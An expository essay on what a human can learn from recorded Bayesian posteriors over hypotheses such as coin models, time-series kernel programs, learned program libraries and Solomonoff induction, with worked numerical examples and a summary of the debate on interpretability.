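# What a posterior over programs or neural network weights can tell a human reader

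## What a recorded posterior contains and when a hypothesis can be read

In Bayesian inference, a learner assigns probabilities to competing hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. The probabilities it assigns before seeing any data are the prior. Each hypothesis gives the observed data some probability, called the likelihood. Following Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior.

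*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) states that in the Bayesian approach "all information conveyed by the data is encoded in the posterior distribution". A posterior log, a record of the posterior after each observation, is therefore a complete account, in a mathematical sense, of what the learner has learned. But how much a person can understand from the log depends heavily on the form of its hypotheses, which can be English sentences, computer programs or lists of a million numbers.

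### Five tosses of a coin

A learner might have three hypotheses about a coin, each with a prior probability of one third: the coin is fair, it lands heads 90% of the time, or it strictly alternates, beginning with heads. The coin comes up heads, tails, heads, tails. The likelihood of that sequence is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625 under the fair hypothesis, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0081 under the 90% hypothesis, and 1 under the alternating hypothesis. The equal priors cancel, so each hypothesis's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of all three, 1.0706. The posterior is about 0.058 for fair, 0.008 for 90% heads and 0.934 for alternating.

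The learner forecasts the next toss by averaging the three hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This average is the predictive distribution, and it gives heads a probability of 0.058 × 0.5 + 0.008 × 0.9 + 0.934 × 1 ≈ 0.97.

The fifth toss lands tails. A log can also record how badly an outcome like this fits the forecast, but it has to include the measure used, because *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) identifies 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. The figures below give surprise in bits, calculated as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the outcome. A single toss of a coin known to be fair scores one bit. The fifth toss scores 5.1 bits, about the same as five heads in a row from such a coin. The last column gives the entropy of the posterior, also in bits, which is high when many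 hypotheses share the probability and zero when one hypothesis has all of it.

| Tosses seen | Surprise at latest toss | Fair | 90% heads | Alternating | Forecast of heads next | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| H | 0.32 | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 | 0.44 | 1.53 |
| HT | 0.84 | 0.187 | 0.067 | 0.746 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| HTH | 0.15 | 0.104 | 0.067 | 0.829 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
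| HTHT | 0.17 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.934 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| HTHTT | 5.06 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The alternating hypothesis gave tails a probability of zero on the fifth toss, so its posterior probability falls to zero and stays there, because multiplying zero by any later likelihood still gives zero. The fair coin's probability rises to about 0.975, although it gave tails a probability of only one half. It rises because the only other remaining hypothesis gave tails one tenth, and dividing by the total makes the remaining probabilities sum to one. A posterior is always relative to the list of hypotheses, so the log would look the same, including the 0.975, if the coin had really been following a five-step pattern that nobody put on the list.

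### The same log under other names

Replacing the three descriptions with the labels "machine 4191" for the alternating hypothesis, "machine 212" for the fair one and "machine 87003" for the 90% one changes none of the numbers in the table. A reader can still check how well the learner forecast each toss and add up the surprise over the whole run (about 6.5 bits). The reader can also see when the probability moved, how far it moved, and how concentrated it was at each stage. For instance, the learner had almost settled on one hypothesis by the fourth toss and dropped it entirely on the fifth.

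A reader can recover a little more than that by running Bayes' rule backwards. The likelihood a hypothesis gave to a toss's outcome is its new probability divided by its old one, times the probability the learner gave to that outcome. Machine 4191 went from 0.829 to 0.934 when the learner had given the outcome a probability of 0.888, and 0.934 / 0.829 × 0.888 is about 1. The same calculation for the other tosses shows that machine 4191 gave probability 1 to each of the first four results and 0 to the fifth.

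The reader loses the content of the belief and the reason for it. A machine that alternates would produce this series of numbers, and so would one that prints heads, tails, heads, tails and then heads forever. Nobody could tell from the numbers alone which of the two the learner had favoured, what either would have forecast for the sixth toss, or that a regular alternation in the data was the evidence that brought the learner to 93%.

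Programmers have had a version of this test since 1976. *Truly Part of You*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, recounts that the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that year to programs that represented "happiness is a state of mind" as a link between two nodes called HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. He advised programmers to replace such names with meaningless generated symbols, such as G1073, and see whether they still admired the system. Replacing every name in the statement, as the essay does, gives G1071(G1072,G1073), which could as well be about hamburgers, and the original names can't be recovered from it.

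McDermott's nodes contained only their names, but Machine 4191 may contain more. A reader who has the machine as well as its number can run it and take it apart to recover part of the lost description. How much they can recover depends on what they want to know.

### Behaviour, mechanism and reference

A reader may want to know three things about a hypothesis. Its behaviour is what it predicts on each input. Its mechanism is how it computes the prediction. The reference of its parts is what they stand for in the world, if anything. People tend to confuse the three because a sentence such as "the coin alternates" conveys them all at once, but a reader can easily learn one without learning the others.

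Suppose the reader runs machine 4191 a million times and it alternates throughout. The reader then knows its behaviour over those runs, but not the mechanism that produces it. The machine might flip a stored bit at every step, count the tosses and check whether the count is even, or read the answers from a stored table with a million entries. The difference affects behaviour at toss 1,000,001, for which the table has no entry. *Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics (2017)* argues on practical grounds that a model in robotics or human-machine interfaces should both predict behaviour accurately and expose its causal mechanism to the system's designer.

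A reader can often understand how a program works without knowing what it will do. Suppose a program checks numbers one by one for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture in arithmetic, printing heads while it searches and tails once it finds one. A mathematician could follow every line and still not know whether tails will ever appear. The difficulty is general, since no procedure can decide for every program and input whether the program will ever finish. The learner in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), which works out a user's intended program from examples, deals with this by running every candidate under a time limit and counting a timeout as an error output.

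Sometimes a reader knows only what a model's inputs refer to. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists some inputs to the FICO credit score, including average account age, debt ratio and number of late payments. The list omits the weights, so a borrower who reads it knows what those inputs stand for but not how the score is calculated or what it is.

A correct label can also mislead. Lipton retells a case in which a model of pneumonia deaths gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This behaviour was easy to see, and the input labelled "asthma" did record asthma. But the asthma patients in the data had received more aggressive treatment, and the lower risk reflected the effect of that treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. Anyone who interprets a hypothesis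 by its labels can be misled in this way, even after checking the arithmetic.

### What a person can read in reasonable time

A hypothesis is legible if a competent person can learn from it, in reasonable time, how it behaves, how it works and what its parts refer to. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as reasonable time. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that the disagreement spans only a few orders of magnitude. He distinguishes simulatability from decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation.

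No format is legible in every case. As Lipton points out, a deep enough decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A path from the top of a tree to the bottom may be short even when the whole tree is enormous, so a person can check any single forecast quickly without ever understanding the full hypothesis. Even in a decomposable model, a part that looks self-explanatory may change its meaning depending on what else the model includes. In a linear model, for example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

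Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people recruited online to run small models by hand, using worksheets that laid out every step, and then to give the output for a slightly changed input. Answers were yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time. Among the 930 participants who passed a check and said they had tried, 77% ran a decision tree correctly, 64% a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and 60% a neural network. On the changed input, 54% were right about the network, which the researchers could not distinguish from guessing. The share who got both answers right was 64% for trees, 46% for logistic regression and 36% for networks.

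These networks had a single hidden layer of three units and at most five inputs. Some people still needed more than half an hour, and participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations to run. Slack and colleagues caution that the cause may be the network format rather than the number of operations, because they didn't test trees or regressions of the same size. The participants were also members of the public with at least a high-school education, not specialists. Even so, the result is evidence against equating a printed mechanism with an understood one, because the worksheets showed the whole calculation. The inputs were letters attached to synthetic data, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. The study thus deliberately removed reference and tested what people could do with the mechanism alone.

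This work has not produced an agreed measure of interpretability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope (2026)* still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories. In practice, it applies those categories by capping the depth of its trees.

### Duplicate hypotheses

A log can be hard to read because it is large and because the same hypothesis may appear in it many times. Two programs with different text can make the same prediction on every input, and a learner that assigns a probability to each program text will record them separately.

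Suppose we replace the alternating hypothesis in the coin example with 1,024 programs that all alternate, dividing its prior equally among them. After four tosses, their probabilities still add up to 0.934, so the forecast of heads is still 0.97, and no later forecast or surprise changes either. But each program now has a probability of only 0.0009, and the entropy goes up by 0.934 × log₂ 1,024, or 9.3 bits, from 0.4 to 9.7. Someone who used entropy to measure the learner's doubt would think it was very uncertain, when it is nearly certain what comes next. Ranking the hypotheses is even more misleading, because the fair coin, at 0.058, now comes first, with 64 times the probability of any alternating program.

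The forecasts stay the same only because the copies split a single prior probability among them. If the learner instead gave each of the 1,026 programs equal prior probability, its forecast of heads on the first toss would be 0.999 instead of 0.80. Each duplicate would then add weight to the forecast it shares with the other copies. This also happens by design in Solomonoff's prior, where every program that produces a sequence adds to that sequence's probability.

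The remedy is to add up the probability of all programs that behave alike and compute the entropy from the totals. Chan and Cotterell do this. Their learner takes its candidates from a language model, which gives probabilities to pieces of source code, and they note that two pieces of code may compute the same function and yet have different probabilities. The obstacle is that no algorithm can decide, for any two programs, whether they agree on every input. Chan and Cotterell therefore draw a finite sample of test inputs and group together the programs that agree on all of them. If N is the number of test inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ every program that matches the target on the whole sample disagrees with it on at most a share

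(ln(1/prior) + ln(1/δ)) / N

of inputs from the same source. For a program with a prior of one in a million, 1,000 test inputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.7%.

Grouping programs by their behaviour on a set of test inputs is good enough for many purposes, but it puts programs that would differ on other inputs in the same group as programs that never differ. Adding test inputs separates some of them but produces more and smaller groups. Grouping by behaviour also discards information about how each program works. Someone who only wants forecasts can treat the bit-flipper and the parity-counter from earlier as duplicates, but they are competing answers to the question of how the learner represents the coin.

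### Why anyone uses programs and networks as hypotheses

Because a person wrote the three descriptions of a coin, a reader can understand them, but they leave out nearly everything a coin might do. Programs cover far more, since any rule a computer can follow can be written as a program, and small programs combine into larger ones. *DreamCoder (2020)*, a system that builds its own library of reusable program parts, treats learning a task as a search for a program that solves it. In Bayesian program learning, as *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language (2023)* describes it, researchers first define a special-purpose programming language for the concepts to be learned and then infer a posterior over programs in that language. The prior lets the learner generalise sensibly from a few examples. People usually design the language, which makes the programs easier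 to read but limits what the learner can express. Chan and Cotterell use Python to escape this limit.

Neural networks can also represent a wide range of functions. A network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, and Arbel and colleagues cite the theorem that even one hidden layer, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Small changes to the weights make small changes to the output, so a computer can improve a network step by step, which it cannot easily do with program text. In a Bayesian neural network, each complete setting of the weights is one hypothesis. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, and researchers, in the words of the primer, "typically lack interpretable semantics on what each unit in the network represents". Different settings of the weights can also compute the same function.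 For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the function.

### Exact, sampled and approximate records

A learner with three hypotheses can store the whole posterior, but one that considers every Python program or every setting of a million weights cannot, because Bayes' rule then requires dividing by a sum or an integral that no one can compute. In such cases, people use the name "the posterior" for a substitute, and the contents of the saved file depend on which substitute the learner uses.

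A sampled record is a list of hypotheses drawn with their posterior probabilities. Each entry is a complete hypothesis that a person can run or inspect. The usual method for networks, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through weight settings so that, in the long run, the share of time it spends in each region matches that region's posterior probability. Arbel and colleagues say the method's main advantage is that its result becomes exact as the run grows longer, but they warn that a good run can take a prohibitive amount of computation when there are many weights. Chan and Cotterell instead draw programs from their language model and weight each draw to correct for the difference between the model's probabilities and the posterior's.

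However, a sample tends to miss rare hypotheses. If we draw 20 hypotheses from the coin posterior after four tosses, all 20 will be the alternating one about one time in four. A learner that kept only those 20 would give tails a probability of zero on the fifth toss, and when tails came, it would have no hypotheses left. Duplicates also make a sample harder to interpret. With the 1,024 alternating programs included, 100 draws would contain roughly 90 different programs, and a reader who did not test them would not see any agreement among them.

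An approximate record stores a formula. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weight setting and centres a bell curve on it, with a width taken from the curvature of the posterior at that point. Variational inference picks, from a family of simple distributions, the one closest to the posterior by a standard measure of divergence. The file holds little more than a central value for each weight and some measure of spread. It is compact, and anyone can draw as many hypotheses from it as they like, but the shape of the formula limits what it can represent. If the evidence about a coin's bias leaves two possibilities, near 10% heads and near 90%, a single bell curve can cover one and omit the other, or it can stretch across both and put its centre at 50%, which the evidence does not support. A network drawn from such a curve may be very improbable under the true posterior, so a reader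 should check that it fits the data before studying how it works.

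## Time-series programs that people can read

A posterior is easiest to read when people have designed its hypotheses for human readers. *Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) presents a learner with such hypotheses for time series, which are measurements at successive dates, such as monthly airline passenger numbers. The hypotheses are short programs that combine a handful of named parts. A sampled record from this learner is a list of expressions such as "linear trend plus periodic pattern", and anyone who knows the parts can work out what each expression implies about the data.

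### Five parts and three ways to combine them

The parts are a constant level (C), a linear trend (LIN), smooth variation (SMOOTH), a periodic pattern (PER) and white noise (WN), which is an independent random error at each date. The learner can add two expressions, multiply them, or join them at a change point (CP), a date around which one pattern replaces another. Each part has one or two adjustable numbers, such as the period of PER.

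An expression defines a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves, through its kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two dates x and x′ vary together. The kernel for SMOOTH is exp(−(x − x′)²/v), which is close to 1 for neighbouring dates and falls towards zero as the gap grows. For LIN it is (x − v)(x′ − v), which describes straight lines that cross zero at date v. The PER kernel depends on the sine of the gap, so dates a whole number of cycles apart have equal values. Adding two kernels adds one pattern to the other, while multiplying them lets one pattern scale the other, as when seasonal swings grow with a trend.

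The prior is a random procedure for writing expressions. At each step it picks one of the five parts, with probability 0.14 each, a sum or a product, with probability 0.135 each, or a change point, with probability 0.03. If it picks a sum, product or change point, it runs again to fill in each side. Ignoring the adjustable numbers, LIN alone has a prior probability of 0.14, and LIN + PER has 0.135 × 0.14 × 0.14, or about 0.0026. The data must therefore be about 53 times more probable under the longer expression for the two to have equal posterior probability.

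These rules also determine how probable each part is before any data arrive. Let q be the probability that an expression has no periodic part. Such an expression is either a single part other than PER (probability 0.56) or a combination of two expressions that both lack PER (probability 0.3 × q²). Solving q = 0.56 + 0.3q² gives q ≈ 0.71, so the prior probability of a periodic part is about 29%. The same calculation gives 29% for a linear trend and 6% for a change point.

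### Scoring and sampling the expressions

A Gaussian process assigns a joint normal distribution to the values at any finite set of dates. The likelihood of an expression is the density of that distribution at the observed values. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of observations, and Saad and colleagues say that series of more than a few thousand points need approximations.

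The grammar allows infinitely many expressions, so the learner samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with a random expression and picks a random point in it. It removes whatever is there and writes a replacement using the same random procedure as the prior. It then calculates

(old size / new size) × (new likelihood / old likelihood)

and keeps the new expression if the result is at least 1. If the result is smaller, the learner keeps the new expression with that probability and otherwise goes back to the old one. The prior doesn't appear in the formula because the replacement already comes from it. Saad and colleagues prove that the distribution of the expression reached in this way approaches the posterior as the number of steps grows.

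### Adding up the probability of a part

Suppose the posterior for a series assigns probability 0.5 to LIN + PER, 0.2 to PER, 0.2 to LIN and 0.1 to SMOOTH. A reader can answer structural queries, such as whether the series has a periodic part, by adding the probabilities of all the expressions that contain the part. Two expressions contain PER, so the probability of a periodic part is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. Only LIN + PER has both a trend and a periodic part, so the probability of both is 0.5. If the series is periodic, the probability that it also has a trend is 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

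The separate totals for each part are less informative than the full posterior. If a reader knows only that LIN and PER each have a probability of 0.7, the probability of both could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. When the record consists of sampled programs, the reader counts programs instead of adding probabilities. If 42 of 60 sampled programs contain PER, its estimated probability is 0.7.

Structural queries also avoid some problems with duplicate hypotheses. LIN + PER and PER + LIN contain the same two parts, so how the probability is split between them doesn't change the answer.

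This works because the designers fixed the meaning of each part beforehand. PER, for example, has the same formula in every expression. If someone replaced the five names with meaningless symbols, a statistician could recover the names from the five short formulas, which nobody could do for McDermott's nodes.

Even so, a part's presence is weaker evidence than it seems. A periodic part with a tiny amplitude barely affects the forecast, and if the period is much longer than the data, the part traces only a fraction of a cycle, which can look like a trend. A query about yearly seasonality should therefore check the period and amplitude as well as the name. PER refers only to repetition in a column of numbers, so the analyst has to know that the numbers count passengers and that people fly more in summer.

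### Sixty programs for airline passengers

Saad and colleagues ran the learner on worldwide airline passenger volume from 1948 to 1960 and drew 60 programs. The table shows how often each structure appears in those programs, alongside its prior probability, calculated as above.

| Structure | Prior probability | Share of the 60 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear trend | 29% | 95% |
| Periodic pattern | 29% | 95% |
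| Change point | 6% | 22% |

The data strongly support a trend and a periodic pattern, both of which are obvious in a plot of the series. A change point is probably absent, with a posterior probability of 22%, but that is more than three times its prior probability. The increase could be weak evidence of a real change, or it could occur because the data favour longer expressions, which have more places for a change point. Chance alone could also move the figure by about five percentage points in a sample of 60.

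All 60 programs also contain white noise, but this is not evidence about airlines, because the published code adds a white-noise term to every program it generates, which a reader could not learn from the log alone.

The paper gives one of the 60 programs in full. Without its numbers, it is (WN + C) × (PER + LIN + LIN) + WN. Saad and colleagues fairly summarize it as a sum of linear and periodic components with white noise. The two LIN parts describe lines that cross zero at different dates, and together they amount to one line with a free slope and height. The summary leaves out the product of WN and LIN, which is noise whose size changes over time and affects how wide the forecast's error bands should be. Although the program has only six parts, a reader has to multiply out the brackets to see everything it does.

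The programs also forecast well, with the lowest error on five of seven series. On the other two, their errors were about one and a half times those of the best method, which for wheat prices was plain linear regression. On the airline data, ARIMA, a standard statistical method, had 1.32 times their error, and Facebook's Prophet had 1.83 times.

The researchers also compared the answers to the structural queries with their own judgments of which structures were present in five real series and a flat line. If a probability above 50% counts as a yes, every answer matched. This is encouraging, but a person could see most of these structures in a plot, so the comparison checks the method but doesn't yet reveal anything new.

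### A log in words

The 2019 learner analyses a finished series. Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, describe a version called AutoGP that can update its posterior as data arrive. It keeps a set of weighted expressions. When a new batch of data arrives, it multiplies each weight by the probability the expression assigned to the batch. If a few expressions hold most of the weight, it copies those and drops the ones with little weight. It then revises the expressions using sampling steps like those in the 2019 learner. One new kind of step can add a periodic part to a linear trend while keeping the numbers already inferred for the trend.

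The result is a posterior log with readable entries. In the paper's example, the posterior is at first spread over many programs, and then a linear trend gets most of the probability. With more data, the probability splits between a trend plus seasonal swings of constant size and a trend multiplied by seasonal swings, which makes the swings grow, before settling on the multiplied version. A reader can see from the log that the two programs differed on whether the swings were growing, and can look at the data to see what settled it. With the coin's numbered machines, a reader could see when the posterior shifted but not why.

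Saad and colleagues tested AutoGP on 1,428 monthly economic series. They report that its point forecasts were more than 14% better than those of widely used alternatives and its interval forecasts more than 6% better, with an average runtime of about 35 seconds per series. They used the best of ten random runs for every method, so a user who runs AutoGP once should expect somewhat less accurate forecasts.

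Other researchers have since used the same approach. *gallifrey* (2025) applies it to astronomical time series and caps the depth of the expressions. *Automated Model Discovery via Multi-modal & Multi-step Pipeline* (2025) searches over the same five parts.

Saad and Walker (2026), in *Probabilistic Seasonality*, use structural queries to seasonally adjust economic statistics. Government agencies remove the yearly pattern from figures such as employment with X-13ARIMA-SEATS, which gives a single estimate of that pattern. Saad and Walker define seasonality as the periodic parts in AutoGP's posterior, so they get a range of possible seasonal patterns with probabilities attached. They use this range to estimate how large a revision later data will force. In the month of the COVID-19 shock, this measure of revision risk was above its historical 95th percentile for four of eight US series, and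 three months later it was for all eight. X-13's largest revision to its estimate for payroll employment came 37 months after the shock.

In simulations with a seasonal signal of moderate strength, AutoGP estimated the seasonal pattern less accurately than X-13 because it does not assume, as X-13 does, that a series is seasonal. AutoGP did better in the longest samples, which contained enough data to identify the pattern.

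### Parts that no designer defined

A fixed grammar keeps expressions readable by limiting what they can express. In *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*, Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026) estimated how much that limit reduces predictive accuracy. They let coding agents (language models that write and test programs) invent new kernels in Python, and compared them with the same agents restricted to combining standard kernels. The unrestricted agents did better in 11 of 12 paired searches, with about 8% less prediction error on a set of mathematical test functions.

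Someone still has to work out what an invented kernel means. One of them, which Suwandi and colleagues call "dual warp–fold", stretches each input and folds it over, so that mirrored points tend to have similar values. There was no existing word for it like "periodic", but a researcher refined the program by hand and cut its error by a further 5.7%, which is good evidence that a person could understand it. Each agent must record the behaviour it expects of a kernel before submitting the code, but the system tunes the kernel's numbers afterwards, so the final kernel may behave differently.

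DreamCoder creates unfamiliar parts differently, by extending its own language. In its waking phase, it writes programs to solve a set of tasks. It then alternates between two sleep phases, one that turns pieces of those programs into new library functions and one that trains a neural network, on programs sampled from the enlarged language, to suggest parts for future tasks. Because the new functions come from a search, no designer has named them. A structural query might return a probability of 0.7 that the program contains function 17. To understand that result, the reader has to unfold function 17 into its components, some of which may be learned functions too.

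*LILO: Learning Interpretable Libraries by Compressing and Documenting Code* (2023) addresses this by automatically naming and describing the functions. These names save the reader work when they are accurate, but a wrong name may be worse than none, so someone has to check each name against the code.

When the hypotheses are ordinary Python programs, as in Chan and Cotterell's learner, searching them for a particular part tells a reader very little, because a loop or an if-statement can serve almost any purpose. This is one reason to group programs by what they output. On CodeARC, a benchmark for reconstructing hidden functions from examples, the learner was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language-model agent. Chan and Cotterell also found that the language model's poorly calibrated probabilities reduced the learner's accuracy. These probabilities serve as the prior, so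 a reader should be cautious about trusting the posterior.

In *Symbolic PFNs (SPFNs)*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposes training a language model to write readable hypotheses in Stan, a language statisticians use for Bayesian models. Any Stan model can generate artificial data. Gwern would collect many models that people have written, generate data from each, and train the language model to recover the code from the data. Given a new dataset, the language model would write a Stan program, and the programs from repeated attempts would act as draws from a posterior over programs. The prior would roughly be how often people write each kind of model.

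Gwern reports no trained system, so nobody can yet say how good the draws would be. He notes that different programs can generate practically indistinguishable data, so there may be no single right answer to recover. He also suggests rewriting all the training programs with simple, uniform names to remove irrelevant variation. This would probably make training easier, but it would remove names such as "rainfall" or "dose" that tell a reader what the variables stand for. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also trains language models on the results of Bayesian inference, but the training target is the posterior over answers. The trained model may give better probabilities, but it does not output a program to read.

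### From a single series to a small world

Programs can also describe how an environment works, such as what happens in a video game when the player presses a key. Earlier systems searched for one large program to cover the whole environment. According to *PoE-World* (2025), they learn from little data, but this search makes them struggle beyond simple grid-based games. PoE-World uses many small programs instead. Each assigns probabilities to what happens next, and the system multiplies these probabilities to get its forecast. From a brief demonstration, it built models good enough for planning in complex Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system in *One Life to Learn* (2025) explores an environment without guidance and writes down the environment's laws as code.

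Small programs are easier to read individually, but in PoE-World they are parts of one hypothesis rather than competing hypotheses. A reader who understands a program about ladders still doesn't know what the model will predict when a player jumps off a ladder towards an enemy, because several programs affect that prediction at once. Adding up probabilities, as in a structural query, doesn't show how the programs interact.

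### Would a model of the whole world be readable?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that explicit models of this sort are no easier to interpret than neural networks. His post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, discusses a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on the labels, and with different ones the same diagram could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. Wentworth says that interpretability is about matching a model's internals to things in the world, and that checking whether a node labelled "tree" represents trees is just as hard as checking whether a neuron does.

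He is right about the labels, as anyone can confirm by changing them, but this only shows that explicit models and networks share the problem of reference. Renaming PER leaves its formula intact, and the formula is short enough to read, so a reader can still see how the time-series program works, which isn't possible with a large network. A later review comment on the post makes a related point about size. A probabilistic program that needs 5 unlabelled parameters is plainly easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but the difference hardly matters when the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, because neither is interpretable.

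A commenter who works on probabilistic programming replied to Wentworth that readable structure is separate from readable names, and that designed hypothesis spaces usually have readable structure. One of the commenter's examples was the 2019 time-series grammar. The airline programs and the later work on seasonality support this claim for small models, but these studies tested forecasts and structural queries, not how well people understood the programs.

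Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepted that small designed models can be readable. He worried about a program that models everything, from the usual colour of tyres to which trick to try on a mathematics problem. He thought such a program might be a billion times more complicated, and expected it to have a vast number of unlabelled parts. The commenter answered that people can already work with some large symbolic models, including the Unity game engine and a simulator of epidemics. These examples show that size alone doesn't make a program unreadable. However, people wrote them, dividing the work into modules and naming things as they went, which doesn't happen when a learner finds a program by search.

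Byrnes returned to the question in 2025, asking readers to imagine a causal diagram with 175 billion unlabelled arrows. He argued that knowing that one numbered node connects to another with a weight of 0.034 would help nobody. He also doubted that a much smaller model would be enough, since an average adult knows 20,000 words and many facts about the things they refer to. Shane Legg's theorem that predicting complex sequences requires a complex predictor supports him here. One reply was that engineers make complicated things secure by restricting how they build them, and that a learner could likewise be restricted to programs that people can analyse. The time-series grammar is a restriction of this kind, but it covers only five patterns in a single column of numbers.

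The experiments so far give more evidence about whether learners can find large programs than about whether people could read them. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports that a language model with 7 billion parameters fails beyond roughly eight interacting rules when it writes an environment's rules as a single program. A stronger model or a modular approach may well get further. But testing Byrnes's prediction would require a learned program with millions of parts, and the ones described here fit on a page or, like PoE-World's, cover a single game.

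## Solomonoff induction: a posterior over every program

The time-series grammar is readable because it allows only five patterns. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner without such a limit, whose hypotheses are all the programs a computer can run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin with making the mathematics rigorous around 1970. Nobody can build this learner, but researchers use it as a theoretical ideal of prediction. Its posterior supports strong guarantees about its forecasts, but its hypotheses are extremely hard to read.

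### The universal prior

The learner sees a sequence of bits and predicts the next one. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, a fixed machine that can run any program. This machine reads the program's bits from left to right and writes its output in the same direction, without erasing anything. Each program begins with a description of a particular machine, coded so that the universal machine can detect where the description ends. The remaining bits are the input to that machine.

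Suppose someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. Any given 10-bit program comes up with a probability of 2^−10, or about one in a thousand, and any given 20-bit program with a probability of about one in a million. The universal prior gives each program this probability. The learner's probability for a string of data x is then the sum

M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

over all programs p whose output begins with x. The sum counts only minimal programs, which, as Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, define them, are those the machine has read completely, and no further, when it writes the last bit of x. Otherwise the sum would count a program again for every string of unread bits that could follow it.

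A sequence x has a high prior probability, M(x), if a short program prints it or if many programs do. To find the probability that the next bit is 1, the learner divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x). The probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Normalizing the prior rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one.

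### Deterministic programs and probabilistic hypotheses

There are two equivalent ways to write down the posterior, and they produce very different logs.

In the deterministic form, each hypothesis is a program that prints one fixed sequence. It gives the data a probability of 1 if its output matches and 0 if it doesn't, so the learner drops it at the first mismatch. If a 20-bit program and a 23-bit program both survive, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the shorter one, however many observations they have matched. Their posterior probabilities rise in the same proportion as other programs drop out. The lengths of the programs therefore determine everything in the log except the eliminations.

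Even in this log, a belief's probability can fall after an observation that fits it, so a fall is not always evidence against the belief. Suppose three programs remain, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only in the first two are all ravens black. The rule that all ravens are black then has a probability of 0.8. The next observation is a black raven, which the first and third programs predicted, but the second predicted a white shoe. The learner drops the second program, and the rule's probability falls to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) shows that with the unnormalized prior, such falls happen infinitely often on any computable sequence that fits the rule, although the learner still becomes certain of the rule in the long run. With the normalized prior, they happen only finitely often.

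In the probabilistic form, each hypothesis gives probabilities to sequences, as "heads 70% of the time" does. Programs can express this too. Some, which Troiani and Murfet call samplers, begin with bits that fix a rule, and the machine uses the bits it reads after them as random numbers. All the programs with the same opening bits make up one probabilistic hypothesis. The probability it gives to the data is the chance that random bits after the opening will produce that data.

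Evidence does shift the odds here. Suppose the rule "heads 70% of the time" takes 20 more bits to write than the rule for a fair coin, so the prior odds are about a million to one in favour of the fair-coin rule. The coin then lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. The fair-coin rule gives that sequence a probability of 2^−1,000, and the 70% rule gives it about 2^−881. The odds are now about 2^99 to 1 in favour of the 70% rule.

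In the deterministic log, the same tosses eliminate nearly all the programs. Measured by weight, one in 2^1,000 of the programs that open with the fair-coin rule survives, compared with one in 2^881 of those that open with the 70% rule. A reader could find the coin's bias only by grouping the survivors by their opening bits. The rest of each surviving program encodes the 1,000 tosses.

Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that the two forms give exactly the same forecasts if each hypothesis is weighted by the probability that random bits begin with a description of it. The probabilistic form covers every hypothesis whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. The more usual weight is 2^−K, where K is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest description. With that weight, the probabilities the two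 forms give to any sequence agree within a constant factor.

Different weights can produce the same forecasts, however. In a discussion under his post, Lang gives an example with three hypotheses, one of which is an equal mixture of the other two. With a coin, the hypotheses could be "always heads", "always tails" and "toss once, then repeat the result forever". A learner that assigns each of the three a probability of 1/3 makes the same forecasts as one that assigns "always heads" and "always tails" 1/2 each and leaves out the third. After one toss lands heads, the learner with three hypotheses assigns "always heads" a probability of 2/3, while the learner with two assigns it a probability of 1. Both still make the same forecasts, so no future toss will show which probability is right.

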